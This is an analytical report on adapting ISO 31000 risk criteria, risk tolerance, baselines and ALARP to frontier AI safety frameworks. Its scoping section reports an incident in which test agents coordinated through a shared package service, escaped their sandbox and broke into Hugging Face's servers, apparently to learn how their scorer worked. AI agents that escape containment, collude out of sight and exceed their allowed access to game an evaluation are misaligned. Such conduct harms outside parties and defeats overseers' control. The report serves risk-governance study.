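# Applying ISO 31000 risk criteria and risk tolerance to frontier AI

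## ISO 31000 and the safety frameworks of frontier developers

ISO 31000 is an international guideline on managing risk, published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies. The current edition, *Risk management* (2018), is for organisations of any size in any industry. Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable AI models, mostly handle severe risks through frontier safety frameworks, which are policies that each developer writes for itself and publishes. These frameworks usually centre on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability in a model, at hacking for example, at which the developer commits to add certain safeguards or halt.

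An organisation that follows ISO 31000 first decides how much risk it may take, then checks whether a given risk exceeds that amount. A developer that uses a capability threshold decides how capable a model may become before it needs stronger safeguards, but often does not state how much risk it will accept. Researchers have proposed closing this gap by giving frontier developers explicit risk criteria (terms of reference for judging how significant a risk is) and a risk tolerance (a level of risk that the developer must not exceed).

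### The ISO 31000 process

The guideline has three parts: a list of principles, a framework and a process. "Framework" here means the arrangements inside an organisation, such as roles, resources and the commitment of top management, and is unrelated to a frontier safety framework. Writers on frontier AI have mainly focused on the process. This section illustrates it with the example of a developer that plans to release a model with some skill at finding security flaws in software.

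The process begins with scope, context and criteria. The developer decides which activities and decisions the exercise covers. It then examines its context, including laws, public expectations, and its own culture and resources. For the criteria, ISO asks it to state how much risk it may take, and of which kinds, given its objectives, and to define how it will judge a risk's significance. To do this, it has to choose how to measure consequences and likelihood, over what period, how to turn them into a level of risk, and how to treat several risks that occur together or in sequence. The developer in the example would have to decide whether ten minor break-ins count for as much as one serious one, and whether to count the harm from one model or from all its models together.

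Setting the criteria before the assessment matters because an organisation that waits for the result can fit the limit to it. Under ISO 31000, organisations should also keep their criteria under review and amend them if necessary. This is sensible when knowledge changes, but the standard does not specify how strong the reason must be for an organisation to loosen a limit it is about to break.

The next step is risk identification, which means finding, recognising and describing the risks. The search should cover causes and events, vulnerabilities, early signs of new risks, the limits of the organisation's knowledge and the biases of the people doing the work. It should also cover sources of risk outside the organisation's control, which in the hacking example would be the habits of criminal groups and the state of other companies' software.

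In risk analysis, the organisation works out how likely the events are, how bad the consequences would be, how well its existing controls work and how confident it can be in the answers. It may use numbers, words or a mixture. ISO concedes that highly uncertain events are difficult to quantify, and that this can be a problem when the consequences are severe. It advises combining several techniques. Most of the risks in frontier safety frameworks are both highly uncertain and severe, so ISO 31000 gives frontier developers the least guidance on the risks for which they would need it most.

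In risk evaluation, the organisation compares the analysis with the criteria. It may then decide to do nothing further, keep its existing controls, analyse the risk more closely, consider treatment, or reconsider its objectives.

The last step is risk treatment, which means choosing and applying measures that change the risk. The organisation can avoid the risk by not starting the activity or by ending it. It can also remove the source, change the likelihood or the consequences, share the risk through contracts or insurance, or retain it by an informed decision. It can take more risk to pursue an opportunity, because ISO's definition of risk includes favourable effects. After applying a measure, the organisation checks whether it worked and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it is not, the organisation treats the risk again and repeats these checks.

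If no measure reduces a risk enough, ISO advises recording the risk and keeping it under review. Stopping the activity is one of the options ISO lists, but ISO does not single it out for this case. A developer that has promised to halt at a capability threshold has therefore accepted a stricter constraint than ISO 31000 would impose.

Three activities run alongside all these steps. The organisation communicates with and consults the people who have a stake in the decision, including about the criteria. It monitors and reviews the process and its results. It also records and reports them, so that managers and oversight bodies can see the basis for a decision. ISO notes that people often present the process as a sequence, but that it is iterative in practice.

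ISO 31000 is guidance. The first edition, ISO's *Risk management* (2009), stated that it was not intended for certification. The 2018 edition lacks that sentence, but it still calls its contents guidelines and phrases its advice with "should". The text has been stable since, and Singapore confirmed its national adoption of ISO 31000 in 2025 without changes. An outsider therefore learns rather little from a developer's claim to follow ISO 31000 unless the developer also publishes its criteria and shows how it applied them.

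ISO/IEC 23894, a 2023 standard from ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission, applies ISO 31000 to AI systems. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) counts it among the standards that primarily address narrow AI, meaning systems for a limited purpose. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks and is used in many products, so even the first step, defining the scope and context, is harder than ISO had reason to expect.

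### The vocabulary

ISO keeps its definitions in a companion document, ISO 31073, *Risk Management* (2022). ISO sells it for 67 Swiss francs, but the Bureau of Indian Standards has put the full text of its identical national edition online, where anyone can read it. The table paraphrases the definitions that matter most for frontier AI.

| Term | ISO's definition, in paraphrase | What it would be for a frontier developer |
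|---|---|---|
| Risk criteria | Terms of reference for evaluating the significance of risk | The rules for deciding whether a given chance of a major cyberattack is too high |
| Risk appetite | Amount and type of risk that an organisation is willing to pursue or retain | The risks the company will take on for the sake of releasing a more useful model |
| Risk tolerance | Readiness of an organisation or interested party to bear the residual risk in order to achieve its objectives | What the company, or the public, is prepared to live with once safeguards are in place |
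| Risk owner | Person or entity with the accountability and authority to manage risk | The executive who answers for cyber risk and can delay a release |
| Risk treatment | Process to modify risk | Filters on the model's answers, tighter access, or a decision not to release |
| Residual risk | Risk remaining after treatment | The chance of a major attack despite the filters |

ISO does not define inherent risk, the risk before any safeguards apply, though the term is usually paired with residual risk. It also does not define a "risk acceptance criterion", the rule for deciding whether an assessed risk is acceptable or needs more treatment. It does define risk acceptance, as an informed decision to take a particular risk.

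The word "tolerance" does not occur in ISO 31000. In that guideline, ISO asks organisations only to specify the amount and type of risk they may take, and it uses "remaining risk" where its separate risk management vocabulary uses "residual risk". Anyone who cites ISO 31000 as the source of a duty to set a risk tolerance is therefore interpreting it. The interpretation is fair, but the vocabulary does not quite support it, because ISO defines tolerance there as a readiness to bear risk. Readiness is an attitude, so an estimate of risk cannot exceed it.

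Other bodies use "risk tolerance" to mean an amount of risk. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it both as a level of risk that an organisation finds acceptable and, like ISO, as a readiness to bear the risk that remains. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025) uses a stricter version of the first sense, defining risk tolerance as a well-characterised level of risk that a developer should not exceed. A frontier safety framework needs this stricter sense because outsiders can tell whether a developer has exceeded its limit only if that limit is stated.

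ISO's definition does usefully tie risk tolerance to residual risk. To tell whether it is within its tolerance, a developer has to know how well the safeguards work as well as what the model can do. ISO adds in a note that residual risk can contain unidentified risk, so an assessment's final figure may well be too low even if every step is right.

### Frontier safety frameworks and capability thresholds

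Developers wrote the first frontier safety frameworks. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in 2023, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind had similar policies by 2024. The practice spread with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which governments and companies announced at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Campos and colleagues list thirteen further developers that agreed there to publish their own frameworks: Amazon, Cohere, G42, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. They set the next summit, in France in February 2025, as their deadline.

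*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk management standards. The frameworks' common elements were a short list of severe risks, thresholds for each, methods for testing models against the thresholds, rules on safeguards and release, and some provision for governance and transparency. The risks are usually chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and the automation of AI research itself.

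OpenAI's framework defines two levels of dangerous capability, "high" and "critical", and applies them in areas that include cybersecurity. Developers usually describe such capability thresholds in words, often through a scenario they want to prevent. A hypothetical threshold for hacking might be that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help. The developer tests the model for that ability. If the model has it, the developer's policy requires specified safeguards, and OpenAI's policy also requires the company to publish certain information about the tests and safeguards.

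Developers design their risk thresholds differently. In the frameworks that Ziosi and colleagues examined in 2025, Amazon used one threshold for each risk, while Anthropic attached a set of security and deployment standards to each threshold. Anthropic modelled this scheme of "AI Safety Levels" loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. Meta based its thresholds partly on outcomes instead of capabilities, and linked them directly to three decisions: stop development, do not release, or release.

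Capability thresholds are more practical than ISO's generic advice because an engineering team knows what to test for and can run the test before anyone is harmed. Some developers also use a less demanding early test to decide when a model needs a deeper examination, a practice Ziosi and colleagues rarely found in general risk management standards. However, as they point out, developers seldom explain how a threshold relates to the likelihood and severity of harm, so a reader cannot tell whether the top level for hacking and the top level for biological weapons represent similar amounts of risk. It is also hard to tell why a developer didn't set a threshold somewhat higher or lower.

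### Risk evaluation and model evaluation

People trained in risk management and people who build AI use the word "evaluation" differently, which causes a good deal of confusion. In ISO's vocabulary, risk evaluation means comparing an analysed risk with the risk criteria to determine whether the risk is acceptable or tolerable. AI companies normally use "evaluation" to mean a test of a model. Ziosi and colleagues place these tests in risk analysis, the step before risk evaluation in ISO's process.

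Suppose a team gives a model a hundred hacking tasks and the model completes sixty. This test is a model evaluation, and its result is a score. To estimate the level of risk from that score, the team has to estimate how many people would misuse such a model, how much more often their attacks would succeed, and how much damage the attacks would do, given the safeguards. Only then can the team compare the level of risk with the risk criteria. This comparison is the risk evaluation, and it leads to a decision to accept the risk, treat it, or study it further.

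Developers often skip estimating the model's risk and compare its capability directly with the capability threshold. This is reasonable if they estimated the corresponding risk when they chose the threshold. A score of sixty tasks out of a hundred, for example, can then stand in for an estimated level of risk. Without that estimate, the comparison shows only whether the model is above or below the threshold, without indicating how much risk that involves. Outsiders usually cannot tell whether developers made this estimate, because they rarely publish their reasoning, though Ziosi and colleagues allow that some of it may exist internally. When a developer promises "evaluations" before a release in its framework, readers should therefore check whether it has committed to a test, a judgement about risk, or both.

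### Proposals to join the two

Campos and colleagues, most of them at SaferAI, make the most complete proposal. They observe that developers' frameworks generally neither build on nor cite the risk management literature. They want a developer to start with a risk tolerance and derive from it measurable limits for the model's capabilities and for the strength of its safeguards. They add a governance structure in which each risk has an owner, the board oversees senior management, and an independent audit function can challenge decisions. They also want as much of this work as possible done before the final training run, when plans are still easy to change.

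Ziosi and colleagues wrote their October 2025 comparison, led by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, mainly for the people who will draft future standards for frontier AI. They recommend keeping practices that developers invented, such as triggers for deeper testing. They also recommend giving reasons for the choice of criteria and linking thresholds explicitly to severity and likelihood, both of which standards do better than the developers' frameworks.

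The 2026 survey of open problems by Ziosi and colleagues, also led from Oxford, lists the unresolved problems at each stage of the risk management process. It sorts them by cause: scientists may not agree on the answer, frontier AI may fit badly with established risk management, or developers may not be doing what everyone already agrees they should. Ziosi and colleagues don't propose solutions, but they warn that some emerging safety practices for frontier AI may undermine established risk management processes.

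## Defining the scope, the harms and the baseline

A limit on risk means little until the developer specifies which models and activities the limit covers, whose losses count, and what baseline to compare the risk with. The developer makes these choices before testing, and they can determine the result. For instance, a developer that assesses only the models it sells will miss any risk from a research model it keeps in the laboratory.

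### Scoping without an intended use

Under ISO 31000, an organisation chooses its own scope, but standards for product safety and for AI are narrower and usually start from what a system is for. The maker of an infusion pump can state that nurses will use it to give drugs at a set rate to hospital patients, and from that an engineer can work out who might be hurt and how. NIST takes a similar approach in its AI risk management framework. According to a 2026 survey by Ziosi and colleagues, the framework says organisations should specify why they are building a system, who has a stake in it and in what setting it will run.

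An engineer cannot state the scope of a general-purpose model in one sentence, because the same model may be used to tutor a child, draft a contract and look for flaws in a bank's software. Ziosi and colleagues concluded in their 2025 comparison that it remains uncertain how developers should set scope and context for such a model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, notes in its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) that risk management in aviation deals mostly with unintended failures, whereas frontier developers also have to plan for people who misuse a model on purpose.

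One partial remedy is to ask how people could foreseeably misuse the model and to define the scope by the resulting harms. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, OpenAI closely tracks a capability if it could plausibly lead to severe harm, the company can measure it, and the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. The outcome must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could achieve it with existing tools, such as those of 2021, without frontier AI. Using these tests, OpenAI chose three areas, which are close to the usual list of weapons, hacking and automated AI research.

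A list this short is practical, but it can leave out dangers that nobody yet knows how to measure. OpenAI keeps a second list of capabilities for further research, including a model's ability to undermine its own safeguards. Misuse scenarios are also hard to list because a model's abilities depend on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it. The 2026 survey found that most organisations do not list these scenarios systematically.

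Developers can also monitor how people use a released model and correct the scope when an unexpected use appears. Before release, they can study comparable systems already on the market, as ISO and IEC advise in their AI risk standard. Monitoring reveals common uses better than rare ones, though, and a rare misuse may show up in the data only after it has caused harm.

Contracts with downstream firms also narrow the scope. A company that sells software to hospitals can tell the developer what its product does and agree not to use the model for anything else, though a contract doesn't stop people who ignore it. Contracts also work less well when several firms modify and combine models. A customer that retrains a model for its own purposes becomes a producer too. Ziosi and colleagues found no standard way to list such dependencies or to say who is responsible where two firms' systems connect.

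The last remedy is to scope a company's internal use of its models separately. Ziosi and colleagues point out that internal use has a well-defined context and can itself cause severe risks. The company knows which staff run the model and what they have connected it to. In principle, this is the easiest part of the scope to write, but events at OpenAI in 2026 showed that a developer can still leave a lot out.

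### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that uses software tools to complete a task. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from an internal research model, though agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI said in its technical report that it had not intended to release the research model.

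The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which they had to exploit flaws in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do without them. It meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but they could install software packages through a shared internal service called Artifactory. Agents used this service to leave each other messages, and exploited previously unknown flaws in it to reach the internet.

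METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of METR, an AI research organisation, and one from Redwood Research, reports that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its models on 20 July.

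Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as set. They had already worked out how to produce the hidden strings, but their logs show they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained them. METR concluded that the main purpose of the attack was to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check the method, so the break-in did not improve the agents' scores.

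Several plausible scope statements would have missed all this.

| What the developer assesses | Would it have covered the break-in? |
|---|---|
| Products, as customers use them | No. The agents were in an internal test |
| Dangerous models, before their external release | Not for the main model, which had no planned release |
| Models that staff use for practical work | Doubtful, because the agents were under test |
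| All training, testing and use in which a model can run code or reach other systems | Yes, if harm to outsiders counts |

For models with "high" hacking ability, OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misuse before external deployment, and safeguards against misaligned behaviour (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) before "large-scale internal deployment". It also required security controls during development. At the "critical" level, it required safeguards during development whether or not OpenAI planned a release. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the newsletter ailabwatch welcomed the attention to misalignment in internal deployment, but noted that only the cybersecurity category triggered the safeguards against it.

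OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, which is large-scale, but a reader could dispute whether a test is a deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) separates research, internal deployment and external deployment. It places testing under research and reserves "internal deployment" for employees' practical work. By those definitions, a rule about internal deployment would not have applied to ExploitGym.

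OpenAI had warned in its 2025 framework that a model skilled at hacking and able to work alone for long periods might bypass sandboxes, the isolated environments in which developers run models. But it had not extended the safeguards on its public products to every internal test. When OpenAI later ran ExploitGym with the instructions and controls of its public ChatGPT product, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell, with the largest drop more than 100-fold. OpenAI also estimated that its monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It had by then improved those monitors using what it learned from the incident, so the estimate may be too favorable.

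An adequate scope statement therefore has to name activities as well as models. It might cover every run, from the first training run onwards, in which a model can execute code or contact another system, with whichever safeguards are actually on during that run. It should also cover agents as a group. METR found that the agents together achieved things they could not have achieved alone, so a developer that tested them one at a time would have underestimated the danger.

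A better scope might still not have prevented the break-in, because a scope statement cannot fix failures to respond to warnings. OpenAI had considered the risk of uncontrolled internet access and built its test environment to contain it. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to agents in an ExploitGym test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several such warnings.

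In August, OpenAI paused some training and required monitoring of written reasoning in all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) and all tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. This rule is close to the last row of the table, but it leaves out weaker models. OpenAI also said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

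### Whose harm counts

OpenAI reported that the incident did not affect its customers' data or how its products worked. An assessment limited to customers would have recorded no harm, even though another company had lost control of some of its servers. The ISO and IEC standard on AI lists a much wider group of stakeholders, including third parties, affected communities and society at large. A developer still has to decide how much weight to give each of them, which depends partly on what it means by risk.

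ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", meaning the organisation's own objectives. Under this definition, the break-in was a risk to OpenAI because it could delay research, damage the company's reputation or defeat its stated aim of benefiting humanity. Harm to Hugging Face counts only if it affects those objectives. A developer with purely commercial objectives could apply ISO 31000 correctly and still give little weight to a disaster for which nobody would hold it responsible.

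ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for people who draft safety standards, defines risk as the probability and severity of harm to people, according to Ziosi and colleagues. They describe its purpose as preventing or reducing harm to people, society and infrastructure. Under this approach, harm counts whether or not it affects the developer's plans.

The Oxford-led survey uses ISO 31000's sequence of steps, which is general enough for any organisation. For the content of those steps, it gives priority to Guide 51, which offers more specific guidance where the main aim is to protect life and physical safety. This priority affects which measures a developer may count as improvements. Insurance, one of ISO 31000's treatments, reduces a company's own exposure but does not make an attack on a hospital less likely or less harmful. Ziosi and colleagues therefore use the term "risk mitigation" instead of "risk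 treatment" and leave out measures that only transfer or accept a risk.

The combination also helps with scope, although this argument is not in the survey. Guide 51 covers product safety, where analysis begins with a product's intended use and foreseeable misuse, and an unreleased research model under test hardly counts as a product. ISO 31000 begins with an organisation's activities, which plainly include running a test. A developer that took its scope from ISO 31000 and its idea of harm from Guide 51 would have had to assess what the ExploitGym agents could do to Hugging Face. If it had taken its scope from Guide 51 and its idea of harm from ISO 31000, it could have limited its assessment to how its finished products affected its own objectives.

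Guide 51's approach has drawbacks too. Some harms, such as the survey's example of risks to fundamental rights, are hard to express as a probability and a severity. Tests of a model's abilities do not reveal those risks either. The definition also leaves out benefits, so a developer that wants to weigh a model's medical uses against its dangers must do so separately.

Developers narrow the harms further by setting a minimum severity. OpenAI's framework covers severe harm, which means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. The Frontier Model Forum puts large-scale economic damage at tens of billions. The break-in at Hugging Face caused far less damage than either figure. High minimums let a company concentrate on the worst outcomes, and OpenAI says other safety work deals with lesser ones. But a smaller incident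 can reveal a weakness that would lead to a catastrophe, so it seems unwise to exclude it from the evidence because it caused less damage.

### Absolute and marginal risk

Safety-critical industries mostly judge a system by its absolute risk, the total chance and severity of harm once safeguards are in place. Many frontier developers look at marginal risk, the risk a model adds compared with a chosen baseline. For example, if a model explains how to make a poison and anyone could find the same instructions with a search engine, its marginal risk is close to zero even though its absolute risk may look alarming.

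The assessment then depends on the baseline. The survey found that developers and researchers compare models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's previous model and competitors' models. The Frontier Model Forum described the choices of its six members as of June 2025, and the table adds the dates from OpenAI's framework.

| Developer | Baseline, mid-2025 | Allowance for what others do |
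|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Tools of 2021 for biological and chemical threats; its researchers' productivity in 2024 for self-improving AI | May adjust safeguards if a rival releases a similar system without comparable protection |
| Anthropic | The world of 2023, for risk before safeguards | May reconsider safeguards if a rival passes, or is about to pass, a threshold without equivalent ones |
| Google | Other widely available models, when adjusting security levels | May make its measures depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones |
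| Microsoft | Currently available tools and information, including models anyone can download | Built into the baseline |
| Meta | Existing tools and resources, including other frontier models | Built into the baseline |
| Amazon | Other public research and existing tools | Built into the baseline |

A fixed baseline and a moving one give very different results over time. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic cyberattack is 1%. Developers then release eight models in turn, and each raises the chance by 0.15 percentage points. A rule with a moving baseline might allow a release if it adds no more than 0.20 points to the existing risk. A rule with a fixed baseline might allow it if the total stays within 0.50 points of the original 1%.

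| After release | Yearly chance of attack | Added by this release | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.15% | 0.15 points | 0.15 points |
| 3 | 1.45% | 0.15 points | 0.45 points |
| 4 | 1.60% | 0.15 points | 0.60 points |
| 8 | 2.20% | 0.15 points | 1.20 points |

All eight models pass under the moving baseline, even though the chance of an attack more than doubles, while the fourth release fails under the fixed baseline. Risk can grow under the moving baseline without anyone making a mistake or breaking a promise, because developers judge each release against a world that already includes the earlier ones. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep".

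A good argument for using marginal risk is that a developer controls only its own decisions. If a rival has already released an equally dangerous model, withholding a second one may protect nobody and may deprive people of its benefits. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a standard fixed in 2023 could put a careful company at a disadvantage while less careful ones carry on, and that companies may be unable to maintain it without rules for the whole industry. A fixed standard also doesn't account for the world becoming more or less dangerous for reasons unrelated to AI.

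The objection to measuring a model's risk against models already released is that developers' decisions are not independent. Each company's release gives the next company an excuse for its own, and a company that compares a new model with its previous one is using risk it created to justify adding more. One reckless developer can also move the baseline for everyone. OpenAI and Anthropic tried to limit this by promising that, if a rival's conduct led them to loosen their own requirements, they would still keep stricter safeguards than that rival. OpenAI also committed to confirming that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to acknowledging it publicly. These conditions are worth having, but if companies promise to be stricter than the least careful one, that company still has a good deal of influence over the standard.

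The argument for marginal risk is also much weaker for accidents than for misuse. A criminal who cannot get one model may use another, so withholding a model may prevent less misuse once a rival has released a similar one. But OpenAI's agents would not have attacked Hugging Face if OpenAI had not run the test, however many other companies had models with similar skills. When a developer's own activity causes the harm, the baseline should be not carrying out that activity, which makes all of the risk marginal.

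European transport regulation uses a stricter comparison called GAMAB, from the French for "overall at least as good". Under this principle, a new system may introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. Every release in the example would fail this test, since each adds some risk. The principle is harder to apply to AI than to railways. New railway signalling usually does the same job as older equipment with a known accident record, whereas a new general-purpose model may do things that no earlier model could. The older models also often stay in use alongside it, so even if each model were as safe as the one before, the total risk could rise because more people were using more models.

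The Frontier Model Forum regards the choice of baseline as an open question. It suggests that developers could commit to safety standards at least as strict as those now common in the industry, and share enough information about their safeguards to make that possible. This would discourage a race to the bottom, but it would not show whether today's common standard is safe enough.

A developer can use marginal risk to judge what withholding a particular model would achieve, and also use a fixed, dated baseline to track the total. In the example, it would report before the fourth release that the model would add 0.15 points, bringing the total increase to 0.60. It would then have to stop or explain why it was exceeding a limit of 0.50, even if every rival had already done the same.

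## Stating a risk tolerance in numbers or scenarios

A risk tolerance is incomplete if it limits the added yearly chance of a catastrophic cyberattack to 0.50 percentage points but doesn't define "catastrophic". An outsider can't tell whether an attack that closes one hospital for a day would count. A developer could add a figure for the damage or describe a scenario. It could also sort risks into tiers, define a band in which it must keep reducing risk, or prohibit certain things without mentioning probability.

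### Probability and severity

Campos and colleagues prefer to express a tolerance as probability times severity per unit of time. Their template is a less than X% chance of causing Y million dollars of economic damage in a year. A developer might set the probability at 1% and the damage at $10 billion.

That could mean the developer promises to keep the chance of causing $10 billion or more in damage below 1% a year. It could also mean the developer multiplies the two figures and promises to keep the average damage below $100 million a year. Campos and colleagues describe the tolerance as a product, but their template reads more naturally as a pair of values, so a developer that uses it should say which it means.

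The product of probability and severity is convenient because it reduces each risk to a single number. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue that using the same unit for different risks, such as expected deaths, helps a company divide its safety effort consistently between them. But the product doesn't distinguish frequent small harms from rare vast ones. Suppose that activity A causes an average of one fatal accident a year, each killing one person, while activity B has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance each year of killing a million people. Both cause an average of one death a year, so a limit on the product treats them alike.

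The consultancy Primatech notes in *Understanding risk tolerance criteria* that people usually find one event that kills ten less tolerable than ten events that each kill one. This preference is partly practical. A country can absorb one more accidental death a year, but it might not recover from losing a million people at once. People also learn from small accidents how to prevent more, whereas an activity with a very small chance of killing a million people would probably run for decades without an accident to learn from.

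A limit on the pair of values avoids this averaging, but it sets only one threshold for harm. A developer that promised to keep the chance of causing $10 billion or more in damage below 1% could cause $9 billion in damage every year and keep its promise. The promise would also allow the same chance of a $10 trillion loss as of a $10 billion loss.

Regulators often deal with this by setting several pairs, which together form a curve. On an F/N diagram, the horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. The limit is a line that slopes downwards, so larger accidents must be rarer. The table applies an invented limit to the two activities.

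| Deaths in one event | Highest permitted frequency | Activity A | Activity B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 10 a year | 1 a year | 1 in 1,000,000 a year |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 1,000 a year | Never | 1 in 1,000,000 a year |
| 1,000,000 or more | 1 in 10,000,000 a year | Never | 1 in 1,000,000 a year |

Activity A passes at every size. Activity B passes in the first two rows but exceeds the limit for the largest events by a factor of ten. The slope of the line determines how much stricter the limit is for larger accidents. In this example, a thousandfold increase in deaths cuts the permitted frequency ten-thousandfold. If the cut were only a thousandfold, N times F would be the same along the whole line, and both activities would pass.

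The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation uses a stepped version. For people outside a nuclear site, it sets an upper level of 1 millisievert of radiation from faults that occur more than once in 1,000 years, 10 millisieverts for faults that occur between once in 1,000 and once in 10,000 years, and 100 millisieverts for rarer faults.

A curve requires more from the developer, who must estimate the chance of harm at each size, including sizes nobody has ever seen. The developer must also justify where it puts the line, and other industries don't agree on where it belongs. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly frequency of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. The looser figure came from British rules on transporting dangerous substances and the stricter one from Swiss rules on fixed installations and tunnels, so a developer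 could copy either and claim to follow established practice.

### What aviation and nuclear limits measure

Writers on AI risk often cite limits from aviation and nuclear power as precedents, but these numbers are easy to misuse because they measure different things.

| Industry | Limit | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | 1 in a billion per flight-hour | Failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely |
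| UK nuclear power | "Unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 a year, "broadly acceptable" below 1 in 1,000,000 | Death of a member of the public, for each plant |
| US nuclear power | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | Damage to the reactor core |
| US nuclear power | 1 in 1,000,000 per reactor-year | A large release of radioactive material |

The US Federal Aviation Administration published the aviation limit in 1988. A billion flight-hours is about 114,000 years of non-stop flight by one aircraft. Campos and colleagues describe it as a limit on catastrophic accidents, but the wording that Koessler and colleagues quote is narrower. It covers "failure conditions", which exclude causes such as a bomb. A developer that used the figure for criminal misuse of its models would be applying it to a kind of danger it wasn't written for.

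The aviation figure is also a rate per flight hour, so the expected number of disasters rises with traffic. If 10,000 aircraft were in the air at all times and each just met the limit, one would suffer such a failure about every 11 years. Frontier AI has no obvious equivalent of the flight hour. As a model gained users, a limit per conversation would permit more total harm, while a limit per company per year would become harder to meet.

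Koessler and colleagues take the UK nuclear figures from ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014, revised 2020). The figures measure the risk to one person, not the chance that a reactor will fail or that at least one person will die. UKOPA (2025), an association of British pipeline operators, says in its guidance that individual risk should refer to hypothetical people at greatest risk, including people off the site.

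A limit on each person's risk of death doesn't limit how many people one accident can kill. Suppose a plant gives each of a town's 100,000 residents a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying in a given year. If accidents kill people one at a time, about ten residents will die in an average year. If the only possible accident kills everyone, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that the whole town will die. Regulators therefore often set separate societal limits for accidents that kill many people at once.

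The gap is wider for general-purpose models, which could harm people anywhere. If about 8 billion people each faced the "broadly acceptable" yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000,000, around 8,000 would die in an average year. A 1 in 1,000,000 yearly chance of human extinction would meet the same individual limit.

The US figures come from *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan's comparison of safety rules in four industries. These figures are the same two numbers as the UK limits, but they apply to events at the reactor, such as core damage, which need not kill anybody. A developer that claims to match "the nuclear standard of 1 in 10,000" could therefore mean the chance of a death, of a damaged machine or of some other event it has chosen.

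ONR does not treat its figures as simple pass-or-fail limits either. Its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* describes the principles as guidance in most cases and as not sufficient on their own as design or operational standards.

### Reducing risk as low as reasonably practicable

The two UK figures are the upper and lower limits of a band. Above the upper limit, the operator may not accept the risk, however much it would cost to reduce. Below the lower limit, the risk is broadly acceptable. In between, the operator must reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

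Koessler and colleagues trace the principle to a British workplace safety law of 1974. In 1986, after leading the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on tolerable risk to workers and the public. HSE (1988) did so two years later.

Under ALARP, an operator has to adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose a monitoring system would cost a developer $5 million a year and prevent $2 million of expected harm. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it, but under ALARP the developer would have to either install it or show that a cost 2.5 times the benefit is grossly disproportionate. UKOPA points out that HSE insists on gross disproportion without defining it, and suggests looking at what others did in comparable circumstances.

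This gives a developer a reason to keep improving its safeguards after meeting the upper limit. With a single limit, a company just below the line could ignore a cheap measure that would halve the remaining risk. Behrens and Özcan report that in UK nuclear regulation, numerical thresholds matter less than the principle of keeping risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), which the Office for Nuclear Regulation applies case by case.

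Critics whom Koessler and colleagues cite say ALARP is vague and can stifle innovation and encourage harmful caution. The vagueness would be a greater problem in frontier AI, because a developer can be compared only with a few rivals whose practices are also new. If they all use weak safeguards, those safeguards will look reasonable. ALARP also needs the upper limit, because without it a developer could accept any risk if reducing it were expensive enough.

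### A described scenario with a probability

When severity is hard to put into numbers, Campos and colleagues suggest describing the harm in words and setting a maximum probability for it. Their example is a chance of no more than 10% a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The example illustrates the format and is not a recommended limit.

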